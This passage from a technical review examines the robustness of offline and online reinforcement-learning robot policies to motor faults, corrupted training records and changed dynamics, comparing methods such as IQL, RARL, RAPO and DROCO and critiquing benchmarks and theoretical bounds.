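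The table gives average returns over 1,000 episodes with no fault, random faults and adversarial faults, in that order.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ (offline) | 2,371 / 1,556 / 282 | 11,414 / 8,036 / 244 | 4,511 / 3,102 / −1,129 |
| TD3+BC (offline) | 3,597 / 2,027 / 424 | 11,713 / 9,034 / 1,227 | 4,715 / 3,317 / −1,209 |
| IQL (offline) | 1,631 / 1,290 / 421 | 9,316 / 6,198 / 313 | 4,175 / 2,851 / −1,503 |
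| PPO (online) | 2,529 / 1,456 / 346 | 6,822 / 6,579 / 5,985 | 5,698 / 4,975 / 2,654 |
| SAC (online) | 3,148 / 1,945 / 445 | 7,664 / 5,610 / 2,841 | 6,070 / 4,226 / 942 |
| TD3 (online) | 3,439 / 2,706 / 487 | 7,076 / 5,801 / 3,713 | 5,154 / 3,349 / 685 |

Under adversarial faults, the offline methods have an average return of 595 on HalfCheetah, compared with 4,180 for the online methods. On Ant, the averages are −1,280 for the offline methods and 1,427 for the online methods. The gap is small on Hopper because every policy's return collapses. Under random faults, the offline methods lose a somewhat larger share of their return than the online methods on all three robots, but their return on HalfCheetah is still higher.

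Ayabe and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability comes mainly from the offline setting itself. Their own tests with other datasets suggest that the data matter at least as much. These are the averages of three methods, with no fault and then with adversarial faults:

| Training data | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2,533 / 376 | 10,814 / 595 | 4,467 / −1,280 |
| Medium-expert | 2,289 / 462 | 9,756 / 1,817 | 4,323 / 1,459 |
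| Medium | 1,733 / 649 | 5,536 / 3,281 | 3,980 / 1,711 |
| Online experience | 3,039 / 426 | 7,187 / 4,180 | 5,641 / 1,427 |

(For Hopper with medium-expert data, the paper prints an adversarial average of 700, but its three results average 462.)

When offline policies are trained on medium data, which come from a less skilled policy, they no longer lose a larger share of their return than online policies on either robot. Under adversarial faults, they lose 41% on HalfCheetah, compared with 42% for online policies, and 57% on Ant, compared with 75%. Ayabe and colleagues attribute the improvement to broader coverage of states and actions. A slower gait might also tolerate faults better, especially on HalfCheetah, where training on medium data roughly halves the undisturbed return. The return falls by only 11% on Ant, so speed is a less likely explanation there.

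### Why corrupted records are poor preparation

Ayabe and colleagues also applied the faults to the recorded actions in the expert data, with a limit of 0.3 for all three robots, and left the rewards and next states unchanged. Training on randomly altered actions raised the average return under adversarial faults from 376 to 444 on Hopper and from 1,689 to 2,036 on Ant, but lowered it from 595 to 437 on HalfCheetah. Policies trained on adversarially altered actions averaged only 454 on Hopper, 857 on HalfCheetah and 1,069 on Ant, even with healthy motors.

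For example, suppose the right torque is 0.5 and the motor delivers 70% of each command. To compensate, the policy must command $0.5/0.7 = 0.71$. But the altered record pairs a torque of 0.35 with the good outcome that 0.5 produced. A policy that copies the record commands 0.35, and the weak motor delivers 0.245. Training on this record therefore reduces the torque further instead of compensating for the fault.

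A defence against corrupted records would not solve this problem. At best, the policy learns the same 0.5 it would have learned from clean data, and the weak motor then delivers 0.35. The IQL policy whose return on HalfCheetah fell from 9,316 to 313 had also learned from clean data. A defended policy might happen to withstand faults better than one trained on clean data, but a score from the undisturbed simulator can't show whether it does.

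Offline learners also have difficulty finding the 0.71, because they stay close to recorded actions. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) points out that a method can't learn to compensate if the action it needs is further from the recorded behaviour than its constraint allows.

*Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (Gao, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports better results with disturbed observations and with datasets that contain noisy transitions. Neither result shows whether a policy still works when a motor is weak.

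### Practising with the fault

Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto train a policy with TD3+BC on clean expert data, then continue training it online for a million steps with faulty joints and without the penalty for departing from recorded actions. The replay buffer stores each commanded action with its real consequences. Storing commands helped the attacker who wanted to mislead a learning agent, but here it lets the agent learn to compensate, because the test has the same kind of fault. For example, the agent can learn that commanding 0.71 now has the effect that 0.5 used to have.

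The normalised scores below are for healthy motors and then for adversarial faults.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 111.1 / 13.7 | 96.6 / 12.1 | 119.9 / −21.0 |
| Online from scratch, adversarial faults | 80.9 / 57.0 | 34.2 / 27.6 | 34.4 / 24.0 |
| Fine-tuned, no faults | 88.5 / 16.7 | 92.7 / 41.0 | 127.7 / 32.9 |
| Fine-tuned, random faults | 102.5 / 57.4 | 93.7 / 51.7 | 134.2 / 56.2 |
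| Fine-tuned, adversarial faults | 84.3 / 83.5 | 89.7 / 55.3 | 130.0 / 91.6 |

Fine-tuning with adversarial faults gives the best score under attack on every robot, but Hopper then walks somewhat worse under normal conditions. Fine-tuning without faults also helps considerably on HalfCheetah and Ant, which supports the idea that broader experience matters.

Longer training with an adaptive schedule improved the results further. The schedule makes faults more frequent when the policy's score rises and less frequent when it falls. After three million steps, scores under attack reached 75.1 on HalfCheetah and 118.5 on Ant. The method also worked when the policy had been trained with IQL, although Hopper's score with healthy motors fell from 107.6 to 73.6.

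These scores probably overstate the fine-tuned policy's robustness, because the evaluation uses the faults that most harm the original policy. A new search against the fine-tuned policy might find a worse fault.

The protection also depends on the kind of attack. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto tried a gradient attack that computes a new $\delta$ at every step, again using the original model. On Ant, the policy fine-tuned with constant faults scored 49.6 under this attack, compared with 72.1 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning against the gradient attack raised the score to 97.1.

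The score of 72.1 also shows that the gradient attack was far from a worst case. The attacker could have chosen the same $\delta$ at every step, and one such constant fault had lowered the original policy's score to −21.0. A tester who used only the gradient attack would have judged that policy fairly robust.

### Training against other disturbances

Nie and colleagues train the policy on a weighted combination of $Q$ and $Q_{\text{adv}}$. Under their strongest attack, which they recompute for each policy, this training raised TD3's return on Ant from 719 to 2,853. On the other three tasks in the table above, the gains were only 287 to 432, and the improved policies still lost about three-quarters of their undisturbed return.

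In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) use more varied disturbances without searching for the worst one. At the start of each training episode, they draw random weights for a small neural network that converts the robot's state into extra joint torques. Unlike a constant $\delta$, this disturbance can resemble friction that varies with a joint's position. In tests that included unfamiliar ground friction, rough terrain and modified dynamics, their policies were more robust than those from existing methods, in simulation and on a real humanoid robot.

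Cha and colleagues also show that changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect on the equations of motion as adding a torque that depends on the state, so torque disturbances can stand in for some changes in the dynamics.

### Testing both kinds of robustness together

A tester can check whether a defence against corrupted records also helps at run time by training four policies, one with the defence and one without it on each of two logs, one clean and one corrupted. The tester then runs each policy under four separate conditions: healthy motors, random joint faults, a constant fault found by search, and a step-by-step attack based on $Q_{\text{adv}}$. The tester should repeat the search and retrain $Q_{\text{adv}}$ for every policy, with equal effort, so that no policy benefits from facing an attack designed for another.

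If the defended policy trained on the corrupted log matches the clean-trained policy with healthy motors but loses as much return under the faults, the defence has protected only the training. If the defended policy keeps more of its return under the faults, it may have become more robust at run time. A slower gait could also explain this result, so the comparison should include a clean-trained policy whose undisturbed return is similar to the defended policy's. A policy fine-tuned with the fault present would show how much of the lost return better control could recover.

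## Testing a trained policy against changed dynamics

A robot whose policy copes with weak motors may still fall when it carries a heavier load or walks on ice. The tests below run a trained policy in a modified simulator, without corrupting any recorded data.

### The robust Markov decision process

The theory replaces the single transition function $P$ with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case return:

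$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; J(\pi, P),$$

where $J(\pi,P)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ when the environment follows $P$.

A policy's worst-case value depends on which dynamics the adversary may choose. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) limits how far outcome probabilities can move from those in the training simulator, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose a step leads to a fall 10% of the time in the simulator. A KL limit of 0.044 lets the adversary raise that to about 20%. If staying upright is worth 100 and falling 0, the expected value drops from 90 to 80.

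A finite limit on KL divergence from the original dynamics rules out any outcome that was impossible under them. MuJoCo's physics are deterministic, so a KL limit around one simulator allows no change. Kim and Sreenath avoid this by mixing simulators with different physical parameters.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far outcomes move, so it also works for deterministic physics. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to reduce the worst case to a search for the lowest-valued state within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true next state. Attackers who falsify recorded next states run the same search. The reduction is exact only if $\varepsilon$ limits how far every outcome can move. The paper's printed definition limits the average distance, so an adversary could move 1% of outcomes by $100\varepsilon$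 if it left the rest in place.

### Rectangularity

For a fixed policy, the robust version of the value function satisfies

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[V(s')\big]\Big].$$

Taking a separate minimum for every state and action is valid only if the set of allowed dynamics is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice at one state and action doesn't restrict its choice at any other. The problem can then be solved step by step. Repeated updates converge to a single solution, and some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal.

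The drawback of a rectangular adversary is that its worst case may be physically impossible. Suppose a drone flies out and back in a steady wind from the east or the west. A headwind on one leg reduces the reward by 10 points and a tailwind has no effect, so the round trip loses 10 points whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular adversary can reverse the wind when the drone turns round, so that both legs face a headwind and the trip loses 20. If a sheltered route always loses 15, the robust policy takes it, although the direct route is better in every wind that could occur.

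*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) shows this caution in a small grid world with one rewarded goal and several penalty cells. With a fairly large rectangular set, the robust policy avoids the path to the goal altogether.

Rectangularity fits disturbances that can change from one step to the next, such as gusts and shoves, better than it fits mass or friction. Most tests hold the physical parameters constant for a whole episode, which Kim and Sreenath point out is weaker than the rectangular worst case. A policy trained against a rectangular set is therefore trained for harsher changes than these tests contain, and may earn a lower return as a result.

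### Attacks that leave some reward within reach

Schott and colleagues keep the separate choices but limit how much harm each can do. An attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if, at every state and action, the best policy for the attacked environment can still achieve

$$Q_{\text{attacked}} \ge Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,\big(Q_{\text{clean}} - Q_{\text{worst}}\big).$$

If an action is worth 100 in the clean environment and 20 under the worst attack, an attack with $\alpha = 0.6$ must still allow the agent to achieve a value of at least 68.

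The parameter $\alpha$ sets how cautious the policy is. In the drone example, the direct route has a cost of 0 in still air and 20 under the rectangular attack, so its guaranteed cost is $20(1-\alpha)$. The sheltered route always has a cost of 15. The drone therefore takes the sheltered route when $\alpha$ is below 0.25 and the direct route when it is above. In the grid world, $\alpha = 0.3$ was enough for the policy to reach the goal again.

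For neural networks, Schott and colleagues train a value function that takes the attack's size as an extra input. At each step, they try 40 sizes, find the largest that meets the condition, and draw the actual size from a distribution based on it. A robot would then face weak attacks on a narrow bridge, where a strong one could make the task impossible, and stronger attacks on open ground.

The neural-network tests used only falsified observations, on HalfCheetah with three seeds, and dynamics attacks were left to future work. Training with $\alpha = 0.6$ gave higher returns than training with attacks of a fixed or uniformly random size. Policies trained against attacks of one fixed size were robust mainly to attacks of that size. The same problem could arise with changed dynamics, but the only evidence on dynamics so far comes from the grid world.

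### Changing the simulator

The simplest test multiplies a physical parameter, such as mass, gravity or friction, by a constant for a whole episode. Other tests change the physics during the episode. For instance, Chen and colleagues either weaken Hopper's motors steadily to 80% of their strength over 1,000 steps or push its torso with 60 newtons for 12 steps out of every 250.

In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues proposed in 2017, a second agent learns where and when to push. It receives the negative of the first agent's reward, and the two train in alternation:

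$$\max_{\pi_{\text{agent}}} \; \min_{\pi_{\text{adv}}} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t, a_t, \bar a_t)\Big].$$

Here $\bar a_t$ is a force on the body, often on the feet or torso. In the action-robust processes of the previous section, the adversary could only alter the motor commands.

This training is often unstable. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues plotted 50,000 training states of a walking robot and found that the adversary kept pushing it into collapsed postures, from which it learned little. The pushes also made the agent's two Q-networks disagree, so taking the lower estimate biased the values downward, much as false next states did in IQL.

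Their method, RACER, changes the adversary's reward to

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\big(r_{\text{agent}} + R(s)\big),$$

where $R(s)$ grows when, for example, the torso drops too low. The adversary therefore earns less when the robot is already close to falling. On the walking task, weakening the attack in risky states gave higher returns than ignoring the risk, while strengthening it there destabilised training.

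RACER also penalises disagreement between its two Q-networks, but the penalty as printed in the paper looks too small to matter. If the networks estimate 50 and 70, their squared errors add up to at least 200 whatever the target, while the penalty adds only about 0.00017 with the chosen coefficient of $10^{-4}$. Scores also rise and fall irregularly as the coefficient changes. Unless the code scales the penalty differently, the apparent benefit may be variation between seeds.

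### Sweeps and searches

Wu and colleagues evaluate their policies in two ways. The first is a sweep, which tries a grid of physical parameters without an adversary and averages the returns. The second freezes the trained policy and trains a new adversary against it, so the policy can't rely on habits learned against its old opponent. RACER's average returns over five seeds were:

| Task | Sweep over physical parameters | New adversary |
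|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 263.5 | 299.9 |
| Hopper-Stand | 131.8 | 190.1 |
| Cheetah-Run | 240.8 | 310.1 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 301.5 | 498.5 |

On every task, returns were higher under the adversary trained to do as much harm as possible than under the average physical change. The adversary did almost no harm on Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole for 500 steps, probably because its force limit was only 0.005, compared with 1.0 on the other tasks. A worst-case score covers only the changes the adversary was allowed to make, and a small push can't reproduce the effect of a much heavier pole.

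A sweep shows where failure begins and whether performance declines gradually or collapses. Every policy is tested under the same conditions, which other researchers can reproduce. However, most sweeps vary only one or two parameters at a time. Testing four parameters at 11 values each, including the normal value, takes 41 settings if only one parameter changes at a time, but 14,641 if every combination is tested. A sweep of fixed values also misses pushes that do harm only at particular moments.

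A search can find such combinations and moments. With the motor faults in the previous section, searches found cases far more harmful than random ones. But a search doesn't measure how common the bad cases are, and a policy may score well only because the search was weak.

RACER had the highest average against the new adversary on all four tasks, but five seeds are too few to establish that lead. On Walker-Run, RACER scored 299.9 and RARL 257.7, a difference of 42 with a standard error of about 31. On Hopper-Stand, RACER's spread was ±191. The comparison also lacks an unprotected agent, because the scores for ordinary SAC come from runs without an adversary.

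### Reweighting the simulators

Kim and Sreenath avoid training an opponent that applies forces. Their method, RAPO (robust adversarial policy optimization), adds two kinds of pessimism to PPO, a standard online learner. One concerns the next state. Instead of searching over every distribution within the KL limit $\varepsilon$, RAPO uses an equivalent formula with a single unknown, $\eta$:

$$\min_{p}\,\mathbb{E}_p[V] = \max_{\eta \ge 0}\left\{-\frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-\eta V}\big] - \frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}\right\},$$

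where $\hat p$ is the training distribution. In the example with the fall, $\eta$ is about 0.008 and the formula gives the worst-case value of 80. A small network predicts $\eta$ for each state. The printed loss trains this network to lower the value, although the formula calls for a maximum, so anyone reimplementing the method needs the algorithm's further step, which adjusts $\eta$ to fit the KL limit.

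The other kind of pessimism concerns the choice of simulator. RAPO keeps a collection of simulators with different parameters and gives simulator $k$ a weight proportional to

$$\rho_k\, e^{-\beta h_k},$$

where $\rho_k$ is its original weight and $h_k$ is the average value of the states it leads to. With three equally weighted simulators, values of 100, 90 and 60, and $\beta = 0.05$, the weights become 10%, 16% and 74%. The policy thus practises mostly where it does badly without abandoning the easier cases. Ordinary domain randomisation, which draws physical parameters at random for each episode, would keep all three weights equal.

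On Walker2d, Kim and Sreenath scaled mass, inertia, friction and torque separately from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values, with five seeds. Between 0.8 and 1.2, RAPO roughly matched PPO. Outside that range, PPO's returns collapsed, domain randomisation slowed the decline, and RAPO kept the highest returns. Removing either of RAPO's two kinds of pessimism made the policy less robust, and removing both reduced robustness the most. The paper gives these results only as curves.

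The friction curves are flat from 1.0 upward because the friction force didn't change there, so half of that sweep didn't test the policy against changed dynamics. Testers can avoid this by checking that each parameter affects the motion before counting it as a test.

A harder task has a quadrotor carry a load on a flexible cable along a set path. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The test doubled both maximums and the range of the random forces. Errors are in centimetres:

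| Method | Crashes, changed conditions | Error, changed conditions | Error, training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

(EPOpt trains on the episodes with the lowest returns.)

The errors leave out the flights that crashed, which makes the methods that crashed most look better than they are. The paper bases its crash rates on 20 flights, but 20 flights can't produce a rate of 12% or 16%, so some rows must use a different number. If RAPO flew 20 times without crashing, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14%, which is clearly better than PPO's rate but not clearly better than domain randomisation's.

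### Learning from one robot and running on another

Qiao and colleagues come closest to testing a defence in training and at run time together, as the previous section proposed, although their training data are shifted rather than falsified. Their learner trains on a tenth of a D4RL dataset from the robot it will control, plus about a million accurately recorded transitions from a robot with a stiff joint or differently sized limbs.

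Their method, DROCO, works as follows:

1. Train several models of the physics on the small dataset from the right robot.
2. For each transition from the other robot, let every model predict the next state, and find the lowest value $V_{\min}$ among the predictions.
3. Use the target $r + \gamma\big[V(s') - \beta\,(V(s') - V_{\min})\big]$ for these transitions, and the ordinary target for the rest.
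4. Train the Q-network with a Huber loss on the other robot's data and a squared error on the right robot's.

If the recorded next state is worth 100 and the lowest prediction is 80, $\beta = 1$ replaces 100 with 80, and $\beta = 0.5$ replaces it with 90. Values of $\beta$ of at most 1 worked for most tasks, which suggests that the method is more often too pessimistic than too optimistic.

DROCO had the best score on nine of 16 datasets when the extra source was stiff-joint data and the policies were tested in the undisturbed simulator. Its total score was 1,105, and the next-highest was 970. On medium-replay data, it scored 26.9 on HalfCheetah, 47.3 on Hopper and 27.7 on Walker2d. IQL trained on the two datasets combined scored 22.1, 40.2 and 12.6 on the same tasks.

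For the run-time test, Qiao and colleagues took the HalfCheetah policies trained on expert data and changed the robot's joints, its limbs, or the next state directly. In the last case, an attacker moves the robot at each step to the lowest-valued state nearby. OTDF and IGDF are earlier methods that select the extra transitions closest to the right robot's physics. The disturbed scores below follow from the published percentage losses:

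| Method | Undisturbed | Slightly altered limbs | Lowest-valued next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROCO | 67.4 | 39.0 | 41.9 |
| OTDF | 79.6 | 29.9 | 21.0 |
| IGDF | 47.6 | 10.0 | 7.6 |

DROCO starts below OTDF and ends above it in both disturbed tests, so its smaller percentage losses are not just the result of a low starting score. With a slightly stiffened joint, DROCO scored 54.4 points, 19% below its undisturbed score, while OTDF and IGDF lost more than half of theirs. This test is easier for DROCO because the extra training data came from a robot with a stiff joint. OTDF and IGDF had the same data, but their selection rules favour transitions that resemble the healthy robot. Qiao and colleagues likewise attribute DROCO's larger loss with altered limbs to the lack of altered-limb examples in training.

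The study doesn't show whether DROCO tolerates false next states. DROCO trains its dynamics models on the small dataset and treats those records as correct, so errors there could undermine the step that provides the robustness.

### Benchmark suites

Papers on robust learning often use their own tasks and disturbances, which makes their scores hard to compare. The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS, 2024) gives continuous-control methods a common set of tests, mainly for uncertain dynamics. Robust-Gymnasium covers a wider range of tasks and disturbs observations, actions, dynamics and rewards, separately or together. According to a comparison by Chen and colleagues, each suite evaluates four robust algorithms.

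RobustRLlib, from Chen and colleagues, has 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones:

| Robust algorithms | Main idea | Designed for |
|---|---|---|
| RFQI | Assume the worst next state within a set | Dynamics |
| RAMBO, ROMB | Learn a model of the physics and push it towards harmful outcomes | Dynamics |
| FWM, PLR-PVL | Train on futures generated by a learned model | Dynamics |
| RARL-PPO, RARL-TRPO | Train against an adversary that applies forces | Dynamics |
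| DR-PPO, DR-SAC | Draw random physical parameters for each episode | Dynamics |
| RAMU, SPiDR | Limit a safety cost when the dynamics are uncertain | Dynamics |
| RORL | Keep values and actions similar in neighbouring states | Observations |
| ATLA-PPO, ATLA-SA-PPO, ATLA-IQL | Train against an adversary that falsifies observations | Observations |
| RSC-SAC, RSC-IQL | Rewrite experience to remove misleading correlations | Meaning of the scene |

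Its 273 disturbance settings form three groups. The main group has 220 settings, split evenly between online and offline methods, and covers locomotion, manipulation, navigation and driving. Another 44 compare kinds of disturbance on Hopper, and the last nine test disturbances from real robotics systems, alone and in combination.

In the main group, 212 of the 220 settings change the physics, and the other eight apply attacks to the actions in a maze task. On the locomotion robots, the settings multiply gravity, body shape and motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1 at the mildest level and by 0.6 or 1.4 at the harshest. Scaling motor strength is the same disturbance as the constant joint faults in the previous section, except that every joint loses or gains the same share of its strength. RobustRLlib classifies it as a dynamics change, so its results for "dynamics" and "actions" overlap and don't match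 the labels in other papers.

Chen and colleagues train each method with five seeds, freeze the policy and run 20 episodes per setting. They rescale returns between fixed reference points for each task and weight all tasks equally. The main comparison covers fourteen robust and six standard algorithms. Both groups score lower at the harshest level than at the mildest, and the robust algorithms' average lead shrinks from 10.3 points to 5.1.

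Part of that lead comes from the learners on which the robust methods build. Comparing each method with its own base algorithm removes this advantage:

| Group | Gain over the average standard method | Gain over its own base algorithm (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed objective | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) |
| Online, changed training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) |
| Offline, changed objective | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) |
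| Offline, altered data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) |
| Offline, generative model | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) |

The generative methods have the largest lead over the average standard method, but all three build on IQL, and they beat IQL itself by only 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fixed dataset limits how much robust training can help, because it may contain no data resembling the changed conditions. Two of the offline rows are each based on a single method.

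### Does the intended disturbance predict the best method?

The Hopper settings are the most direct test of a trained policy against changed dynamics. The action disturbances are random noise, a constant offset, and a rule that subtracts part of each action the policy commands. The dynamics disturbances are pushes, small random changes to the state, and motors that are weak, fading or fluctuating. Among the online methods, DR-SAC did best with changed dynamics and delayed commands, and ATLA-SA-PPO did best with disturbed observations and actions. The best offline method depended on the disturbance.

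Chen and colleagues' online results only partly support their conclusion that the disturbance a method was designed for doesn't reliably predict its strengths. DR-SAC and ATLA-SA-PPO each scored highest on the disturbance they were designed for. ATLA-SA-PPO also scored highest on actions, but none of the 17 methods targets actions, so a method designed for something else had to lead there. In the main group, too, the methods that vary or model the physics had the highest scores in their online and offline classes. The disturbance a method was designed for is still a reasonable first guide for a tester who expects changed physics.

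Differences in training also make the rankings less certain. ATLA-SA-PPO trained for about 5 million steps, following its original configuration, while plain PPO trained for 2 million. DR-SAC trained with gravity, body shape and motor strength scaled by factors of 0.9 to 1.1, so the mildest locomotion settings were at the edge of its training range.

RobustRLlib is a very broad sweep, in the sense used above. None of its dynamics settings uses a trained adversary, and its action attacks follow fixed rules instead of searching for the greatest harm. A policy that scores highest on it could still fail badly against an adversary trained for that policy, as in the last test of Wu and colleagues.

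Combined disturbances were harder than any single one. Chen and colleagues ran two tests on ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL, the strongest online and offline methods they tested. One test, on Hopper, varied friction, mass and motor strength, added pushes and torque noise, and delayed each command by one or two steps. The other disturbed a robot arm that pushes an object. Both methods fell below half of their undisturbed scores. In both tests, changed dynamics lowered scores more than any other single source of disturbance.

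Measuring return alone can also miss dangerous behaviour. In a simulated task where a robot arm opens a drawer, DR-PPO and SPiDR both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes when friction, mass and delays were outside the training range. However, SPiDR kept the strain on the joints within the allowed limit in 84% of episodes, while DR-PPO did so in none.

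## What can be proved about the damage corruption does

A proof covers every attack within a stated budget, as long as its assumptions hold, while a test covers only the attacks that somebody tried. The proof is useful only if its assumptions fit the task and the maximum loss it allows is smaller than the whole return. The main bounds for offline learners fail at least one of these conditions on the locomotion tasks.

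### A bound for IQL

Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse IQL does after training on $N$ partly corrupted transitions than after training on clean data:

$$V^{\pi} - V^{\tilde\pi} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2M}\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\sqrt{\epsilon_1}+\sqrt{\epsilon_2}\big) + \frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}.$$

$\pi$ is the policy from clean data, $\tilde\pi$ is the policy from corrupted data, and $R$ is the largest possible size of a reward. The errors $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ measure how imperfectly each policy copies the weighted actions it trains on, and they usually shrink as the dataset grows. The second term is the damage from corruption, which depends on the cumulative corruption $\zeta$ from the discussion of budgets. Each transition $i$ adds $2\zeta_i$ to $\zeta$ for the error in its expected Q-target and $\log\zeta_i'$ for the distortion of the action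 probabilities.

The coverage constant $M$ is the largest ratio, across both the clean and the corrupted case, of how often IQL's ideal policy takes an action in a state to how often that state-action pair appears in the data. It is at least 1, and it grows when pairs the policy uses are rare in the data.

The ideal policy is the exact solution of IQL's policy loss, namely the behaviour policy with each action's probability multiplied by the exponential of its advantage. The proof has three steps:

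1. Split the loss of return into three gaps: from the learned clean policy to the clean ideal, from the clean ideal to the corrupted ideal, and from the corrupted ideal to the learned corrupted policy. The first and last are the copying errors.
2. Turn the middle gap into a difference between action probabilities, which costs at most $R/(1-\gamma)^2$ times its size. Pinsker's inequality limits that difference by the square root of a KL divergence. Averaging over the recorded states instead of those the policy visits multiplies the divergence by at most $M$.
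3. Limit the divergence one record at a time. At transition $i$, corruption changes the ratio between the two ideals by a factor of at most $(\zeta_i')^2 e^{2\zeta_i}$. The average logarithm of these factors gives the term $\zeta/N$.

Distorted action probabilities raise the bound far less than wrong targets do, because they enter it through a logarithm. A tenfold distortion adds 2.3 to $\zeta$, while an error of 10 in a target adds 20. The experiments show a similar pattern for random noise, where false next states do more harm than false actions.

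### Putting numbers into the bound

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the corruption term is $20{,}000\,R\sqrt{M\zeta/N}$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, no return can exceed $100R$, so the bound is informative only when $M\zeta/N$ is below 0.000025. For the Walker2d file, which has 302,000 transitions, $\zeta$ would have to stay below about 7.5 even with perfect coverage. The standard test alters about 90,600 of those transitions, and spreading that limit evenly across them would allow each a target error of about 0.00004.

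One false next state can exceed the whole budget. $\zeta_i$ must cover every value function between 0 and $100R$, including one that gives the true next state a value of $100R$ and the false one a value of 0. With $R = 1$, that record adds 200 to $\zeta$. The proof uses the condition only for the optimal value function, so a narrower definition would work, and small shifts in posture would then count for less. The average error would still be above 0.00004.

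If $\zeta$ grows more slowly than $N$, the corruption term vanishes as the dataset grows. Yang and colleagues call this a mild assumption, but at a fixed corruption rate $\zeta$ grows in proportion to $N$, so more data of the same quality doesn't shrink the term.

The proof also assumes that IQL has learned the optimal value function despite the corruption. False next states seem to harm IQL mainly by ruining its value estimates, so the theorem does not cover the most likely cause of IQL's worst failures. A separate result shows that, with the Huber loss, Robust IQL's estimates converge to the correct values even if the errors in the Q-targets have heavy tails, provided that the errors average zero. An attacker who picks low-value next states violates that condition, and random noise in the next states probably does too, because the resulting errors in value are mostly downward.

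A bound this loose is compatible with any score, including the good ones IQL achieved with randomly corrupted actions, so none of this means that IQL is fragile.

### The condition on actions

In each recorded state, neither the ratio of recorded to true action probability nor its inverse may exceed $\zeta_i'$ for any possible action.

Suppose the behaviour policy moves left or right equally often, and corruption relabels 30% of the left moves as right. The share of left moves falls from 50% to 35%, so $\zeta_i'$ is 1.43 and its logarithm is 0.36. If the same were true in every state, the corruption term would be about $12{,}000R$, or 120 times the largest possible return.

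With continuous torques, the condition cannot hold. A log almost never contains exactly the same state twice, so the recorded torque has a share of 1 in that state and every other torque has a share of 0. If the behaviour policy could have chosen any of the others, the ratio is infinite, even in clean data. The coverage constant has the same problem, because a running robot soon reaches states that are not in the log. Strictly, the theorem applies only where the same states and actions keep recurring. A version for robots would need a smooth estimate of the recorded action probabilities, and the proof would have to account for the error in that estimate.

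### Bounds for learners built to resist corruption

Other researchers designed learners so that they could prove guarantees about them. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let an attacker inspect the whole dataset and replace a share $c$ of the transitions arbitrarily. Their learner works backwards from the last step of an episode and estimates values by regression that tolerates outliers. Ye and colleagues consider an attacker who alters rewards and next states while the data are being collected, with a total effect of $\zeta$ on the expected targets. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) study problems with more features than trajectories and let the attacker rewrite a share $c$ of whole trajectories.

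The bounds in the table, except IQL's, are for linear decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features. If the states and actions are few enough to list, $d$ can be the number of state–action pairs. An episode has $H$ steps, and $s$ is the number of features that matter. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the error that would occur even with clean data.

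| Result | What the attacker may change | Loss due to corruption | What the data must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, IQL | Any element, by a total of $\zeta$ | $R\sqrt{M\zeta/N}\,/(1-\gamma)^2$ | What IQL's two ideal policies do ($M$) |
| Zhang and colleagues, full coverage | A share $c$ of transitions, without limit | $H^3c/\xi$ | Every direction in feature space ($\xi$) |
| Zhang and colleagues, partial coverage | The same | $H^2 d\sqrt{\kappa c}$ | One policy, used for comparison ($\kappa$) |
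| Ye and colleagues | Rewards and next states, by a total of $\zeta$ in $n$ episodes | $d\zeta/n$ | Every direction in feature space |
| Tran and colleagues, full coverage | A share $c$ of trajectories, without limit | $H^3 s\sqrt{c}/\xi$ | Every direction in feature space ($\xi$) |
| Tran and colleagues, partial coverage | The same | $H^3\sqrt{\kappa s c}$ | The best policy ($\kappa$) |

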